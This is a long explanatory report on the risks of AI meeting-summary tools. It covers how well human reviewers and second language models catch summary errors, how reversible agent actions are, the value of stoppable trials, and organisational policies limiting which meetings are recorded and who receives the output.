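Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two results, following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine didn't point out. For example, Owen's colleagues might chase him for a guide he never promised, or assume that nobody objected to March because the summary lists no objections.

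Wrong AI suggestions can make even experienced reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

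These figures do not carry over to meeting summaries, because rating a mammogram is a difficult judgement and the researchers made up the suggestions. But the radiologists had the source record in front of them the whole time, and it didn't protect them from the wrong suggestions. They also saw a run of correct suggestions first, which can happen with summaries too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later, so a team whose first ten summaries are good may check the eleventh less carefully.

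Other studies find much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a percentage in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and changed their initial judgement to match contrary AI advice in only 67 of 560 assessments. They were wrong to change in 38 cases and right in 29. The 38 mistakes are about 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so this figure is not the share of bad advice the experts accepted and should not be compared with Biro's two thirds. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

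*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their normal work. But Biro's physicians were also experts doing something close to their normal work, so expertise cannot be enough to prevent automation bias.

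The order of work may matter more. The pathologists had formed a view before they saw the advice, while Biro's physicians began from a finished draft. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that fits this pattern. Some physicians received material from a chatbot before they saw patients, but they still examined the patients themselves. The researchers could not tell these physicians' notes from those of other physicians, which suggests that they were not copying the AI's assessments. The trial measured the chatbot's influence, though, not how many of its errors the physicians noticed.

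A team that plans to send finished summaries to busy readers should assume that d is closer to one third than to nine tenths until it has measured d. Attendees may do better because they remember the meeting, but readers who were absent will probably do worse.

### What helps people catch more

The most promising method is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Before opening the summary, Ruth could spend a minute writing down what the team decided, what she promised, and any condition someone attached, then look for each item in the summary. This is especially useful for catching omissions, because "legal hasn't cleared it" will be on her list even if the tool left it out.

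Corrections should also take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when correcting them took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. Owen is more likely to correct a false action item if he can strike it out in the email itself than if he has to write to the person who runs the tool.

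The same report suggests giving users accurate expectations of the system. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is too general to help. It would be more useful to tell the team that the system most often gets names, amounts and tentative remarks wrong, and to give an example from one of their own meetings.

People may also check output better when it comes in small pieces. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that writes short notes while a support agent is still dealing with the customer. The agent can correct each note as it appears, with the conversation fresh in mind, and later notes reflect the correction. Writing notes by hand fell from 10% of agents' working time to 3%. Wu and colleagues do not report what share of errors the agents caught, and they found that some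 edits reflected personal preference and did not improve the note.

Supplying more evidence is less reliable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), researchers offered participants evidence on both sides of a question and paid bonuses for good performance, but only 62.6% looked at both sides in every round. People will probably not always open links to the recording either. The links make checking possible, but the team still has to decide who will check and when.

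All these methods come from other kinds of work, so their effect on meeting summaries is a guess. A team can find out by planting a few errors in summaries of meetings its members attended and counting how many the members find.

### Does requiring review make flawed tools acceptable?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to the person who will check it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

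Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification.

His argument is uncomfortable when applied to the meeting tool. The case for adopting the tool includes the claim that "staff can correct errors", but nobody has to show that they do. If Farida's missing warning leads to a premature announcement, people will probably first ask why Ruth didn't notice the omission. They will ask only later, if ever, why the tool left the warning out or why the team sent summaries that nobody had approved.

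Weak review is better than none if everything else stays the same. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors prevents a third of the losses from missed errors, which may be well worth ten minutes. But Green argues that everything else doesn't stay the same. Suppose the promise of review persuades the team to use the tool for client meetings, where an uncorrected error causes five times the loss. With d at one third, the expected loss per error is then more than three times what it would have been in the internal meetings with no review (two thirds of five, against one).

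Another reply is that human performance depends on the conditions, so an organisation can improve it. The experiments partly support this, since people do better when they form their own view first and when checking is easy. Cobbe and colleagues' records would also show whether the oversight was happening. This is consistent with Green, who objects to assuming that oversight works and asks for evidence.

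Green is writing about governments' use of algorithms, often for serious decisions about people, so requiring public review before a team uses a notetaker in its weekly meeting would be excessive. His demand for evidence is still reasonable, because the team can meet it with a short test. If the team won't run one, it should assess the tool as though d were zero and ask whether the use is still acceptable.

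### Whether a second model can do the checking

Since people miss so much, an organisation might use another language model to read the transcript and summary and flag problems. The results of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on whether this works.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and human annotators assess AI-written notes on 522 customer-support cases. Both followed the same guidelines and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each note covered the customer's issue, recorded what the agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. An expert auditor supplied the right answers. The model did better on almost every measure and worked about fifteen times as fast. It found 58% of the notes that failed on promises, against 33% for the annotators, and 73% of the untruthful notes, against 46%. The annotators were slightly better at finding notes that failed on the customer's issue, with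 63% against 59%. (The paper doesn't say so, but its figures make sense only if they count faulty notes as the thing to be found.)

The model's lead rests on few cases. Judging from the percentages, only about a dozen notes failed on promises, and the model found seven of them while the annotators found four. Around 60% of the model's alarms about promises and truthfulness were false.

Stewart-Evans and colleagues got a far worse result from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They planted 39 errors in data that a researcher had extracted from ten documents, then asked the model to compare the data with the documents. It found two of the errors. It approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates and missed that whole columns and rows had been swapped.

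The two models had very different tasks. GPT-4o answered narrow questions about one case, while Claude had to review a large table against five documents at a time, with instructions the researchers had deliberately kept simple. Both models date from 2024, so a difference in generation does not explain the results. An office worker who pastes in a transcript and types "check this summary" is giving the model something closer to Claude's task.

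Newer models find more errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 at about 30 cents a paper, and the weakest system caught 30. Running the same model again didn't find more, but different systems missed different errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

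Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could be numerous. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven configurations he lists together made more than 3,600. Some will be duplicates, and others may concern real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to read them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports false alarms for a checker of AI research papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of its 316 alarms, and in a separate test the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

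Models have trouble detecting omissions even when they have the source. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, one sound and one containing a single error, and tried eight ways of asking a model to judge them against the transcript. The models rated the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers didn't solve the problem.

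Changing the task did help. A model asked whether anything is missing has no particular text to check. Fox and colleagues had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, much as Ruth does with her own list. The better of their two versions caught 36.9% of the notes that had omissions. Both versions missed the omission when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, as could happen if a summary dropped Farida's warning from the launch decision but mentioned the legal review under another heading.

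| Test | Checker | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, support notes | GPT-4o | 58% of failures on promises, 73% of untruthful notes | About 60% of alarms |
| Stewart-Evans and colleagues, extracted data | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 39 | Not reported for the planted errors |
| *To Err Is Human*, AI research papers | An AI checker | 60% of 90 | 17% of alarms |
| Litvak, psychology papers | GPT-5.5, the best system | 71 of 100 | Not measured |
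| Fox and colleagues, medical notes | A model that lists facts first | 36.9% of notes with an omission | 6.2% of sound notes |

The rows measure different things and do not rank the models. They suggest that a checker should answer specific questions, such as whether Owen agreed to this task or whether anyone attached a condition to this decision, and that it should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the summary. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that an agent's success should be verified with evidence from outside the model's own account. A checker that sees only the transcript will approve Farida's £50,000 licence every time.

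A model can add to what people catch, as long as they keep looking for errors themselves. Suppose the checker finds 58% of the errors and the attendees find a third. If they miss errors independently of each other, together they catch 72%. If the attendees look only at what the checker flags, the total can't exceed 58%, and it may fall well below that once they have seen enough false alarms to start ignoring the flags. The team should show the flags only after people have compared the summary with their own lists.

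## Reversibility: what can be undone after an error

The tool recorded Ruth's tentative remark about dropping Leeds from the pilot as a decision. Suppose it also adds an action item for Owen to tell the client's Leeds office that it is out of the pilot. If the team doesn't catch the mistake until later, anyone can still correct the text in seconds. Undoing what people did because of the text is much harder, and perhaps impossible once Owen has written to Leeds. The team can also stop using the tool, which prevents further errors but doesn't undo the message to Leeds.

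### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's classification, from a November 2026 preprint, has five classes and counts as reversible only what the responsible party can undo with the authority and tools it already has.

| Class | What recovery takes | Office example | What an agent may do by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a calendar | Act alone |
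| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, that leaves things acceptably close to how they were | Booking a room that has a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
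| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the consequences or makes up for them | Sending confidential figures to a client | Never act alone, though a person may authorise it |

The classes apply only when an action worked as requested. They cover an email that reaches the intended recipient with a false claim in it, but not a fault that sends the email to the wrong address.

R1 requires restoration to the earlier state, while R2 allows compensation that makes up for only part of the damage. The remaining damage can be trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted a certain kind of database table, the database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before, so they put the operation in R2. The remaining damage can also be large, and they warn that being able to issue a refund does not show that the refund would cover all the consequences.

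An error can be undone exactly only if the earlier state is recorded in full, the responsible party can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An activity log might meet only the first of these requirements. The third is the hardest for a meeting summary to meet, because summaries are written for people to read and act on.

### How many actions can be undone

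Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools, the individual operations (such as reading a file or posting a message) that 20 software packages offer to AI agents. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are irreversible and only 15% are fully restorable. These figures count tools and don't measure how often agents use each one.

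The labels are also only drafts, which the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the two authors, was the only reviewer and rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools (50.7%), put 67 in a higher class and put six in a lower one. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, but Sufi gave only two tools that label.

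Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the 50.7% as a measure of accuracy, and it would be a poor one because the two sets of ratings aren't independent. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could perform the recovery. These are the second and third requirements for restoration, and they depend on the workplace as much as on the software. An organisation can adopt the classes, but it will have to assign them itself. When in doubt, it should choose the higher class, since nearly all the disagreements in the review were in that direction.

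### When undoing an error destroys other work

Restoring a saved copy also removes any work people have done since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that an agent had edited. In some runs, they added a later edit, such as a colleague might make, either in a separate paragraph or on the same line.

| Recovery method | Later edit in a separate paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
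|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has touched the file since | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge, taking out only the agent's edit | Removes the error and keeps the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone |

Each result held for all four versions of the file tested. When a method left the file unchanged, both the colleague's work and the error remained, and a person had to correct it. A check that only compared the file with its starting state would have passed the first method every time.

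Undoing an AI agent's change in Git, a system programmers use to track versions, can remove the wrong change. The standard method is to step back one version. If a colleague has saved a newer version in the meantime, this removes the colleague's change from the current version and leaves the agent's in.

Whether recovery works can depend on details that few people would think to check. In tests that closed and restored a browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a box with formatting was lost in all three. The tests were small and used artificial files, with edits made one at a time. They show that such failures happen but don't measure how often.

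If the tool adds a false task to the team's tracker on Monday and somebody notices on Wednesday, restoring a backup from before the error would remove the task along with everything people entered on Tuesday. Deleting the single task is safer. Before relying on a recovery method, the team should test it on a tracker that people have kept changing after the error.

### One wrong action item, from draft to completed work

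The item about Leeds becomes harder to undo with each step. Waghmare and Sufi wrote their classes for single software operations, but people carry out some of these steps, so applying the classes takes some judgement.

| Where the error has got to | Correcting the text | Undoing the effects | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private draft that one person can see | Delete the line | There are none | R1 |
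| The email to the eight attendees | Send a correction | Readers can change their plans if they see the correction in time | R2; R4 if someone forwards it outside |
| A task in the tracker, assigned to Owen | Delete the task | Easy until Owen starts work | R1, then R2 |
| Owen's message to the Leeds office | Send a second message | The client knows that the team considered dropping Leeds, and may not believe the retraction | R4 |
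| Leeds has cancelled its training and reassigned two people | Makes no difference by now | Needs the client's cooperation, and some of the lost time is gone for good | R3 at best |

An error in the tracker is easier to correct than one in the email, even though the tracker comes later, because a task sits in one place while every reader has a copy of the email. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change that happens to trigger a notification by how easily someone can reverse the change itself. They admit this convention is debatable, and a reviewer who counted the notification would choose a higher class. If the client can see the tracker, the task has already disclosed the supposed decision.

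Owen might ask Farida to approve his message before he sends it. She may spot the mistake, but if she doesn't, her approval doesn't make the message any easier to take back. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make this point about agents in regulated work. Whether a person must approve an action is a design decision, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action and on what undoing it would take in practice. In the formula for expected loss, approval can raise d, the share of errors caught in time, but it doesn't change r, the share put right afterwards.

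Sending an email can be reversible or irreversible, depending on who receives it. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They class this as reversible because staff who receive a misdirected document can correct the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The two positions are compatible because Safin and Balta are discussing colleagues who know what the email is for, while Waghmare and Sufi are discussing people outside the organisation.

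The best time to catch an error is before the item leaves the draft. Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which the agent writes a provisional entry and a separate step makes it official. If the entry is wrong, someone discards it and the official record doesn't change. In the team's tracker, an item from a summary could appear as "proposed" until the person it names accepts it. Owen would then see the Leeds item while it was still in R1, and he should know that he never promised it. Staging slows the process, and Owen may click "accept" without thinking.

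### Corrections that do not reach everyone

Suppose the summary goes to eight attendees, and two of them forward it to three colleagues each, bringing the total to 14 readers. On Wednesday, Ruth notices the error and replies to the original list. Her correction can reach at most eight of the 14, and only if all eight open it. The other six are also the least likely to find the error themselves, since they weren't at the meeting.

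An error can also spread to places that an emailed correction won't reach. Somebody may paste the line into a project plan or mention it on the phone. The tool may also read it again, because some notetakers, like the systems tested in *OSynth*, use their own earlier notes as context for the next meeting. If Ruth corrects the error by email but doesn't change the stored summary, next week's summary may refer to "the decision to drop Leeds". Two documents would then support the false version and look like independent evidence.

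Delay also gives people more time to act on the error. An hour after the email, r is high, because most readers haven't done anything and everyone remembers the conversation. A month later, someone has to establish what Ruth said, find out who relied on the email and negotiate with people who have made plans. So r falls and c_fix, the cost of correcting the error, rises.

The team can slow the spread of an error in a meeting summary by sending a link to one stored copy instead of the text. Anyone who opens the link after an edit will see the corrected version, including people who got the link from an attendee. People who have already read the old version may have no reason to look again, so when the team corrects a material error, it should also tell them what was wrong and what to do about it. For example, it could write: "We did not decide to drop Leeds. If you have told anyone that we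 did, please let Farida know today."

### Drafts that become the record

Some drafts go uncorrected because nobody rereads them until there is a dispute. *AI transcription*, a guide for businesses by the law firm A&O Shearman, warns that errors in AI records may resurface months or years after a meeting, when the AI record may be the only one left and therefore hard to disprove. A summary can become the official record without anyone choosing it, because it is what the organisation kept.

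Under English practice, a company that expects litigation must suspend routine deletion of any material that may be relevant, including AI-generated records of board and committee meetings, according to Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026). A wrong AI-generated draft then has to stay on file, but the company can still attach a dated correction. The correction will carry more weight if it was written soon after the meeting than if it was written after the dispute began.

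A false record can have effects even if nobody in the meeting believes it. Clifford Chance gives the example of an AI summary that reports a decision about the workforce when the board is still considering its options. Many countries require employers to inform or consult employee representatives about significant changes, sometimes with criminal penalties, and the mistaken summary could trigger this duty too early. It could also limit the board's freedom to consider other options. The Leeds summary made the same mistake when it turned a suggestion into a decision, but the consequences here would be far more serious.

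Both firms recommend treating the AI's output as raw material. A&O Shearman suggest automatically labelling it as an AI-generated draft and having a named meeting owner control who receives it. Clifford Chance advise that a company's written policy should call AI summaries temporary aids for preparing minutes. The company secretary then writes the minutes, the board approves them as the official record at its next meeting, and the company deletes the AI material unless it has a legal duty to keep it. UK companies must keep board minutes for at least ten years, so it helps to be clear which document counts as the minutes.

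Formal approval works as a remedy because it gives everyone a set time to object while they still remember the meeting, and because it leaves one authoritative text. A team that meets weekly could do the same in two minutes by reading out last week's decisions and action items before starting on this week's.

But approval settles only what the record says. If Owen wrote to Leeds on Thursday, rejecting the item on Monday is too late. People may also approve the minutes without reading them, and an error is harder to dispute once everyone has formally approved it than when it is in a draft. Clifford Chance wants tools set by default to delete their output after a short period, but the transcript is most useful when somebody questions the draft minutes. A board that meets quarterly therefore has to keep the transcript for more than a quarter, or it will be gone before the directors approve the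 minutes. For the weekly team, keeping recordings for a month is enough.

### Whether reversibility matters more than severity

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a July 2026 paper on AI in software security, Ghanem lists five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action: consequence, reversibility, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and exposure to attackers. He calls reversibility the most important "because reversibility converts an error into a cost". Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, do not accept reversibility as a replacement for severity.

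The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Ghanem allows full automation only if an action is quick to undo, low in consequence, easy to check and not exposed to attackers. An action that fails any one of these tests drops to the same next level down, where it runs within limits that a person has set in advance. Reversibility gets extra weight mainly when there is no time for a person to review the action. His example is blocking a suspicious source of internet traffic, which must happen at once. The block expires by itself, so a mistaken one soon ends.

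Meeting summaries are seldom that urgent, so this reason for putting reversibility first hardly applies to them. Two cases also count against any fixed ranking. If Owen spends an hour on slides that nobody wanted, he can't get the hour back, but it hardly matters. If a payroll clerk acts on a false note and suspends someone's salary, the clerk can restore every penny the following week, but the error is still serious because the employee may have missed the rent by then. Ghanem is right that reversibility turns an error into a recoverable loss, but somebody still has to ask how large the loss is and who bears it.

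Canada's impact levels for automated decisions also use reversibility, as does the EU's AI Act. Before the European Commission adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider, among other factors, how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The provision, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*, adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, so reversibility does not make a grave harm acceptable. An organisation could adopt the same rule by judging severity first and giving credit for reversibility only to uses that pass that test.

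### The value of a trial that can be stopped

The option to stop using a tool matters even before anything goes wrong, because it makes starting more worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out this reasoning for the decision whether to develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be in its natural state. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open. If people will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

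Suppose the team is considering the meeting tool for two half-years. There is an even chance that it will suit their meetings and bring a net benefit of £1,000 per half-year. Otherwise it will cost them a net £1,200 per half-year in errors and wasted work. A half-year with the tool is therefore worth −£100 on average (½ × £1,000 − ½ × £1,200).

| What the team does | Expected result over the year |
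|---|---|
| Never adopts the tool | £0 |
| Commits to the tool for the whole year | −£200 |
| Tries it for half a year, learns nothing and stops | −£100 |
| Tries it for half a year, learns whether it works, and continues only if it does | −£100 + ½ × £1,000 = £400 |

If the team compares only the first two rows, it should refuse the tool. In the last row, the same tool with the same odds is worth trying. The team still expects to lose £100 in the first half-year, but it has an even chance of gaining £1,000 in the second and no longer risks losing £1,200. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the gain over the better of the two fixed commitments. Here that gain is the whole £400.

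Let B be the benefit of using the tool in the second half-year, which nobody knows at the start. A team that will learn B before it has to decide can expect E[max(B, 0)], the average of the best choice in each case, which is £500 here. A team that must decide without learning B can expect only max(E[B], 0), the best choice given the average, which is £0. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that the first quantity is never smaller than the second, and that this doesn't depend on risk aversion. The first is never smaller because anyone who receives information can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher adds that generations of analysts, himself included, nevertheless used the second calculation.

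The original argument recommends waiting, but it can also support trying something, depending on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it arrives with time, whatever people do. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) describes later work on cases in which people can learn only by acting. In those cases, it is best to go ahead on at least a small scale.

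The meeting tool is a mixture of the two. If the team waits, it will learn from other organisations' experience, and the tools may improve, but it won't learn whether this tool can follow the team's eight members or whether they check what they receive. For mixed cases, Attanasi and Montesano find that it is often best to commit partially. They also assume, more realistically than some earlier work, that people learn more from a larger trial, as drilling deeper is more likely to settle whether there is oil. The team would learn very little from a trial on two quiet meetings with good microphones.

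As the third row of the table shows, a team that doesn't count errors during the trial will know no more at the end than at the start, so the option to stop will have gained it nothing. The OECD chapter similarly notes that delay is worthless if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. It also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what a forest is worth. A team should likewise estimate the tool's everyday costs and benefits first, even if the tool is only on trial.

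### What makes stopping harder

So far the example assumes that the team can stop for free. If stopping costs an amount X, the team pays it in the half of cases where the tool disappoints, and the trial is worth £400 − X/2. At £800 the trial is no better than never starting. Above £1,200 it is cheaper to keep a bad tool for the second half-year than to stop, so the option to cancel has no value even if the contract allows it, and the trial is worth minus £200, the same as signing up for the whole year.

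X tends to grow while the tool is in use, partly because people lose skills. Writing good minutes while following a discussion takes practice, and a team that hasn't done it for a year will do it badly at first. Ghanem sees the same problem in security work, where people who no longer do routine tasks lose the practice that keeps them competent to intervene. He recommends scheduling unaided work and measuring how well people do it. The team could switch the tool off for one meeting a month and take turns writing the minutes, which would also give it human notes to compare with the tool's.

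Contracts can also make it more expensive to stop using a tool. A discount for a one-year term may turn the case in the last row of the table into the one in the second. Records are easier to overlook than contract terms. Clifford Chance advise companies to check whether they can export their records, and what will happen if the service ends or the supplier is bought, goes out of business or discontinues the product. If each summary links to a recording on the supplier's website, closing the account may break every link, leaving the team with old summaries that nobody can check. The team should export the recordings it still needs before it cancels.

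Finally, the team may no longer have a working alternative to the tool. If the team switches it off on Friday after a serious error, someone has to take the minutes on Monday, and people who missed the meeting have to know where to find them. People may also have come to rely on the tool's summaries, such as a manager who now reads them instead of attending. The team should name the person who will take over the minutes and ask that person to take them once during the trial, while going back is still easy.

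## Bounded scope: limiting inputs, readers and actions

An error does less damage if few people read it and the tool can do little in response to it. The team can limit the damage in advance by restricting which meetings the tool records, who receives the summaries, what the tool may do by itself, and what people may use the summaries for.

These limits also keep the tool in the conditions under which the team tested it. Suppose a trial on meetings of eight colleagues, who know each other and speak into decent microphones, finds a material error in one summary in ten. That error rate may not hold for a forty-person call or a negotiation with a supplier, where there are more voices and unfamiliar names, and an error could do far more harm.

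### Which meetings and data go in

Limiting inputs keeps the tool away from conversations where an error would be serious, or where even an accurate record could do harm. Organisations usually set this limit with a written list.

The *DWP Generic Recording and Transcription Policy* (2026) covers staff and suppliers of the Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's benefits ministry. Abiola's *AI Governance Card* (2025) sets a baseline that each Maryland state agency may tighten. Harvard's *Administrative Staff Policy on Generative AI (GAI) Use* applies to administrative staff in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The World Health Organization publishes short entries that pair an allowed use with a disallowed one, such as those in Pujari's *External facing* (2026).

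| Organisation | What must stay out | Tools that outsiders bring |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Work and Pensions | HR and line-management investigations, meetings with citizens, customer data and personal information about staff, unless someone has approved an exception | Not covered, if the department doesn't control the call |
| Maryland | Personnel discussions, legal consultations, IT security, and details such as health or immigration status | Forbidden |
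| Harvard FAS | "Level 4" data, such as medical records and bank details | Forbidden for Harvard meetings |
| World Health Organization | Sensitive or confidential matters, if an outside host's tool is recording | Allowed when an outsider hosts, if staff treat everything said as public |

All four insist on approved tools for their own meetings, so that they know where the recordings go. The WHO names two products, Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai, that Pujari lists as not allowed.

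They differ more on content, and Harvard's own pages are inconsistent. FAS staff may upload a meeting transcript to an approved tool if it contains nothing above Level 3, which includes performance reviews. Harvard's *AI Assistant Guidelines* says to switch assistants off for anything at Level 3 or above, and gives employee performance as an example. The first rule covers transcripts uploaded after a meeting and the second covers assistants used during it, but the sensitive material is the same, so a manager could follow whichever rule was more convenient.

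Data levels also differ between institutions. Northwestern University's *Zoom AI Companion for Meetings and Risks of Third-Party AI Bots* allows its notetaker only for Levels 1 and 2 and places health information at Level 3 and above, while Harvard FAS puts identifiable medical information at Level 4. Before copying another organisation's threshold, an organisation should check what each level covers.

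Lists of meeting types are easier to follow than limits on data. An organiser knows beforehand that a meeting is a disciplinary hearing and can leave the tool off, but nobody can predict when someone will mention a colleague's operation, which is personal staff information under the British policy. A limit on data therefore needs someone ready to pause the recording. Harvard provides a sentence for this, which suggests stopping the assistants for now and offers to accommodate anyone with accessibility needs. The offer matters because a deaf colleague may be following the conversation through the transcript.

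The default setting also matters. The British policy makes meeting organisers responsible for switching off automatic recording, while Maryland tells staff to decide each time. An organiser who forgets to switch off automatic recording may record a dismissal, which is a much more serious mistake than forgetting to start a recording and having no summary of the weekly meeting.

The Department for Work and Pensions also requires users to verify transcriptions "in all circumstances", with no exemption for routine meetings. Harvard FAS asks staff to review summaries before sharing them, and Maryland calls review essential. The department's rule is the strictest but may be the hardest to follow. Its main reason for allowing recordings is to let people catch up on internal meetings. Someone who missed a meeting can verify the transcript only by playing the recording, and then has little need for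 the transcript. The policy also doesn't set a method for checking transcripts.

### Why legal, disciplinary and confidential meetings stay out

Legal privilege depends on confidentiality, and transcription creates more ways to lose it, as Linklaters warn in *On the record* (2026). For example, Foley & Lardner's *AI Meeting Tools* notes that the supplier may store the transcript on its own servers, under standard terms that don't recognise privilege and may let the supplier train models on the contents. According to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times, corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start.

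Someone could lose their job over an invented admission or a missing denial in the transcript of a disciplinary meeting. Employers' lawyers also warn that even an accurate transcript preserves remarks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and that the employer may have to hand it over in a later lawsuit.

Excluding the AI tool protects the employee by keeping its errors out of a disciplinary file. It also lets the employer avoid a full record, sometimes at the employee's expense. Linklaters acknowledge that a verbatim record arguably removes disputes about what people said. An organisation that excludes the tool should therefore still keep a record. A human note-taker whose notes both sides can correct would reduce the risk of error without leaving the employee to argue from memory.

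Other confidential meetings are out of scope partly because people may speak less freely when a tool is recording. Foley & Lardner warn that employees may soften their remarks or delay reporting a problem, and recommend keeping the tools out of internal audits and sensitive strategy discussions. Harvard's *Guidance on AI meeting assistants; data privacy principles* also mentions the risk of stifling conversation. Neither source measures the effect, but an audit is meant to find problems, and losing one honest answer could easily do more harm than spending an hour writing minutes.

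### Who receives the output

Limiting the readers means fewer people can act on an error, and the team knows whom to tell about a correction. The usual controls are a fixed mailing list and access permissions on the stored copy. The team's tool emails only attendees, but an American employer seems to have had trouble with the same limit.

Marathon Engineering dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, during a video meeting in February 2025. According to her lawsuit, her managers stayed on the call after she left, and one said he hoped to replace her with "a relatively strapping young man". The AI notetaker, Fireflies.ai, was still recording, and it automatically emailed her a link to the whole transcript, as Legal 500's *Before You Hit “Record”* (2026) recounts. She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her allegations are unproven.

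If the account is right, the transcript was accurate and went to someone on the list of attendees, which didn't show when each person was present. Linklaters had described almost the same sequence as a hypothetical six weeks before Waninger sued. The email harmed her employer but gave her evidence she could hardly have got otherwise, so not everyone would call it a failure. But the same setting could send remarks about a colleague's health to a client who had left the call early.

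Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) recommends disabling automatic sharing. Legal 500 adds that someone should be responsible for confirming that the recording stops when the meeting ends. The team can easily adopt both measures, and having Ruth approve each summary before it goes out would give her a chance to catch errors.

Foley & Lardner want the reviewer to go further, removing informal comments and matching the text to the organisation's preferred tone. Removing gossip is sensible. But an objection such as Farida's warning about legal clearance can sound out of tone too, and a reviewer allowed to adjust the tone may remove it. It would be safer to let the reviewer correct mistakes and cut irrelevant remarks, but not remove disagreements.

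The law can also give access to readers the organisation didn't choose. Maryland treats AI transcripts of its agencies' meetings as public records, so anyone may request them. A court can also order a private company to disclose AI transcripts of its meetings.

### Consent, and the supplier as a reader

The supplier may keep the recording and train its models on it, which makes it a reader that participants may not have agreed to. US federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents. California requires everyone's consent for confidential conversations, and Maryland tells its agencies not to record if one participant objects. Maryland lets an organiser obtain consent by saying in the invitation that anyone who wants to opt out should decline the meeting. An employee can hardly decline the weekly team meeting, so it is better to ask aloud and switch the tool off if anyone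 minds.

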